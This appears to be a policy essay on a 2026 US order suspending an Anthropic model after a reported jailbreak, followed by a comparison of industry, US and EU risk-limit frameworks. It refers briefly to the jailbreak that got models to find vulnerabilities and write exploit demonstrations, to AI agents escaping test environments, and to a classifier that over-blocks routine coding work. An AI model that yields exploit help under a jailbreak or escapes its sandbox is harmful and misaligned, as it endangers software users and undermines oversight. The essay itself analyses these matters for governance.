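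Anthropic also tested weaker models on the examples from Amazon's report. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

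When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier therefore did little to keep those flaws from an attacker. The classifier would be more valuable if the same technique could also get Fable to find flaws that Opus cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report. Trying the technique on much harder code would have been a better test, because a strong model and a weak one can both find an easy flaw.

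According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers rated highly the same safeguards that the Commerce Department had just treated as inadequate. The testers and the department may have been judging different things, since safeguards can be the best in the industry and still leave too much risk.

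Some observers doubt that the jailbreak was the real reason for the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order grew out of a long feud over the limits Anthropic wanted on military uses of Claude. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* strongly criticizes the administration but acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without a public explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment.

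### Should any bypass stop a release?

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be reason enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so applying this standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose testers find a new narrow jailbreak each time a model has been available for ten days, and the developer and the government take 18 days to deal with it, as they did with Fable. The model would then be unavailable for 18 of every 28 days, or 64% of the time. If the model were suspended only for universal jailbreaks, and testers found one after each year of use, it would be unavailable about 5% of the time.

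But officials could reasonably want a pause without believing that a jailbreak is serious, if they don't yet know how far it goes. A pause is worthwhile if

$$\Delta p \times H > C,$$

where *Δp* is how much the pause reduces the chance of a serious attack, *H* is the harm from such an attack and *C* is the cost of the pause. If a pause costs users and the developer $500 million and the attack would do $50 billion of damage, the pause has to reduce the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. That might be plausible on the first day, when nobody has checked what the jailbreak can do. It is much less plausible once testers have shown that other public models do the same thing.

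The uncertainty about Fable could probably have been reduced faster. Anthropic said on the day of the order that other models could find the same flaws, and government testers could have checked this within days. A temporary order that expired unless the government produced evidence would have allowed for the uncertainty with less disruption. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create roughly this power, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

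Neither a developer nor a government department is an ideal judge of whether to pause. The developer loses sales during a pause, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack, so it has a reason to underestimate *H*. Officials would get much of the blame for an attack they could have prevented, but they lose little when programmers can't use a model, so they have a reason to underestimate *C*.

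An agreed severity scale, such as the one Anthropic began drafting with Amazon and others after the order, would leave less room for both biases. Fable's jailbreak would probably have received the lowest rating if harder tests had confirmed Anthropic's account that it gave attackers nothing new.

### Should the limit apply to marginal or absolute risk?

Anthropic defended Fable mainly on marginal risk. It said its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry, and that the jailbreak added nothing to what those models could do. This is a good defence of a single release, because withdrawing Fable would not protect anyone from an attacker who could get the same help from GPT-5.5. But applying the same argument to every release would let the total risk keep growing.

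Suppose the models now available lead to one serious attack a year, and a regulator permits any new model that raises the current risk by no more than 5%. Five developers each release four models a year, and every model just meets the limit. After one year and 20 releases, the expected number of attacks is

$$1.05^{20}\approx 2.7$$

a year. After two years it is about 7. Every release was legal, and none added more than about a third of an attack a year.

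A fixed baseline would prevent this gradual rise. If the regulator in the example compared every model with the situation before the first release, the twentieth would count as adding about 1.65 attacks a year, not 0.13. Anthropic uses something like this in CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

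A different problem with an absolute limit is that no developer can meet it alone. A developer that stopped whenever total risk was too high might lose its business and make hardly anyone safer, because malicious users could switch to its competitors.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It had previously committed to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. GovAI notes that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections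 would set the pace of AI development.

But any developer can make that argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to follow its recommendations for the industry in some situations where it is confident its competitors are doing so too. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's regular risk reports are also meant to be open about absolute risk, even when a model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. That makes the total risk easier to see but does not limit it. Limiting it would require somebody with authority over every major developer, and Anthropic itself says third-party governance is probably the best way to implement its recommendations.

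### Who sets the limit now?

The main standards come from three companies, the US government and the European Union. The US standards are the misuse guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a testing framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The EU standards are the AI Act and a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with it.

| Standard | What it asks about remaining risk | Who can enforce it |
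|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Maintain or improve current protections against known chemical and biological weapons, and publish an assessment of overall risk | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Before releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee |
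| Google's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Before releasing a model that reaches a critical capability level, make a safety case that the risk is acceptable | Google's internal governance bodies |
| NIST's misuse guidelines (draft of January 2025) | Measure and reduce marginal risk, with no fixed limit | Nobody |
| US voluntary testing framework (August 2026) | Give the government early access to the most capable closed models; no published limit | Nobody directly, but the government has used export controls |
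| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the code, release a model only if they are acceptable | European Commission |

The companies' frameworks use words such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently" without setting a maximum probability of disaster. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't limit how likely it may be. Some older industries have numerical limits. For example, Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats an industrial hazard as intolerable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of dying each year. A similar limit for AI would be very hard to apply, because nobody can estimate the risk from a model nearly as precisely as the risk from a chemical plant.

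Anthropic's industry recommendations call for an argument instead of a number. For a model that could help people with basic scientific training make a known weapon, a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover both use of the developer's products and theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

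Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the company released Mythos 5, a model whose status under that threshold was unusually unclear. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic had said in April that it would probably revise the wording, but a developer that writes its own threshold can't expect outsiders to take this on trust. According to Anthropic (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports since April and has had to approve the reviewers. This is a useful check, although the whole policy remains voluntary.

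OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google's framework says that one developer's precautions are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them. All three companies have therefore recognised the problem of acting alone, but none can solve it with a policy that binds only one company.

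Some laws now make company frameworks partly enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its promises. But the company still chooses how much risk to accept, so a lax framework is easier to comply with than a strict one.

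### The American guidelines and testing framework

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guidelines, whose latest version is still a draft, cover the process from identifying risks to disclosing how a company manages them. The Institute lets developers meet its seven objectives in whatever way they consider appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and concedes that some objectives may be impossible to achieve fully with current science. The guidelines help developers that already want to measure their marginal risk, but they give nobody the power to stop a developer that doesn't want to measure it.

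The testing framework began with the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed a week before the launch of Fable 5. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release, and it does not address how much risk is acceptable.

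The White House has kept the resulting framework secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. It excludes open models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove. The nonprofit Protect Democracy, which sued for the text in September, explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the public does not know which companies take part or what legal authority the framework has. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 relevant records, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

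There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published cyber test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. But the government could explain its procedures, and what happens when it finds a problem, without revealing the test.

Critics from different political camps say the framework is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, the government reportedly cleared the model for broad release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that the executive order had created an involuntary approval system. OpenAI agreed to the request, but it had a strong reason to do so because it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product.

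According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order alone, without an existing law or a new one from Congress. Export controls gave it a way to stop a particular model ten days after Trump signed the order, but they are a crude way to manage misuse because they restrict access by nationality, and an American criminal with a jailbreak could do just as much damage as a foreign one.

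### The European rules

The EU AI Act is the only standard in the table that gives a public authority explicit legal powers over the remaining risk. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Unlike the American framework, the Act applies these duties to open models too.

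Under the code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, a developer defines tiers of risk before a release, based mostly on what the model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

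Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test models itself, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can require new safeguards based on its own evaluation. A developer has the right to be heard before it is fined, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic received no comparable explanation or hearing before it had to suspend Fable.

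Even under the EU's rules, the developer first proposes how much risk is acceptable. This makes some sense, because the developer knows the model best. But the Commission needs enough skilled staff to recognise a poor argument, or it will approve whatever developers propose.

### Stricter limits, fewer blocks or better defences?

People who want stricter limits argue that voluntary measures leave too much to the companies. In response to AI agents escaping from test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and a government able to respond before the next major incident. The case for binding rules is especially strong for biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic could kill people who never used the product or agreed to the risk, and nobody could undo it. Anthropic did not notice that its biological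 classifiers were off on contractors' platforms, which suggests that even a relatively open company needs outside checks.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes government vetting. It argues that standards should grow out of practitioners' experience, and that licensing could protect established companies from new competitors. That is a real danger if small developers have to complete the same paperwork as OpenAI. A regulator can reduce that danger by applying the rules only to the most capable models, as Anthropic recommends. Learning from experience also works much better for frequent, limited harms such as fraud than for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

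Security professionals complain instead that safeguards often stop the people who repair software. The technique in Amazon's report was very close to an ordinary request to find and fix flaws in a program. After Anthropic blocked it, a programmer with a legitimate reason to ask had to accept a weaker model's answer, while an attacker could go to another company. The export controls also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. Approved American organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and other partners were still waiting when the controls ended.

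Those drawbacks are a good reason to be lenient about tasks that many other models can do, but a weaker reason to unblock abilities that only the strongest model has.

A third group would put more effort into limiting the damage from attacks. CSIS wants defenders to get powerful cyber models before attackers do. It also recommends faster development of vaccines and treatments, and stricter screening of DNA orders. Better defences would reduce the harm from any one jailbreak, so society could safely accept somewhat weaker safeguards.

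Trump's executive order includes some measures of this kind. It created a clearinghouse in which the government and companies coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute repairs. It also told officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

But defences often arrive late. CSIS reports that the US government's update to its DNA screening framework, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later. The developer also earns money from a release, while the hospital has to pay someone to install the repairs. A regulator that relaxes its limits because of better defences should therefore check that hospitals and laboratories are using them.
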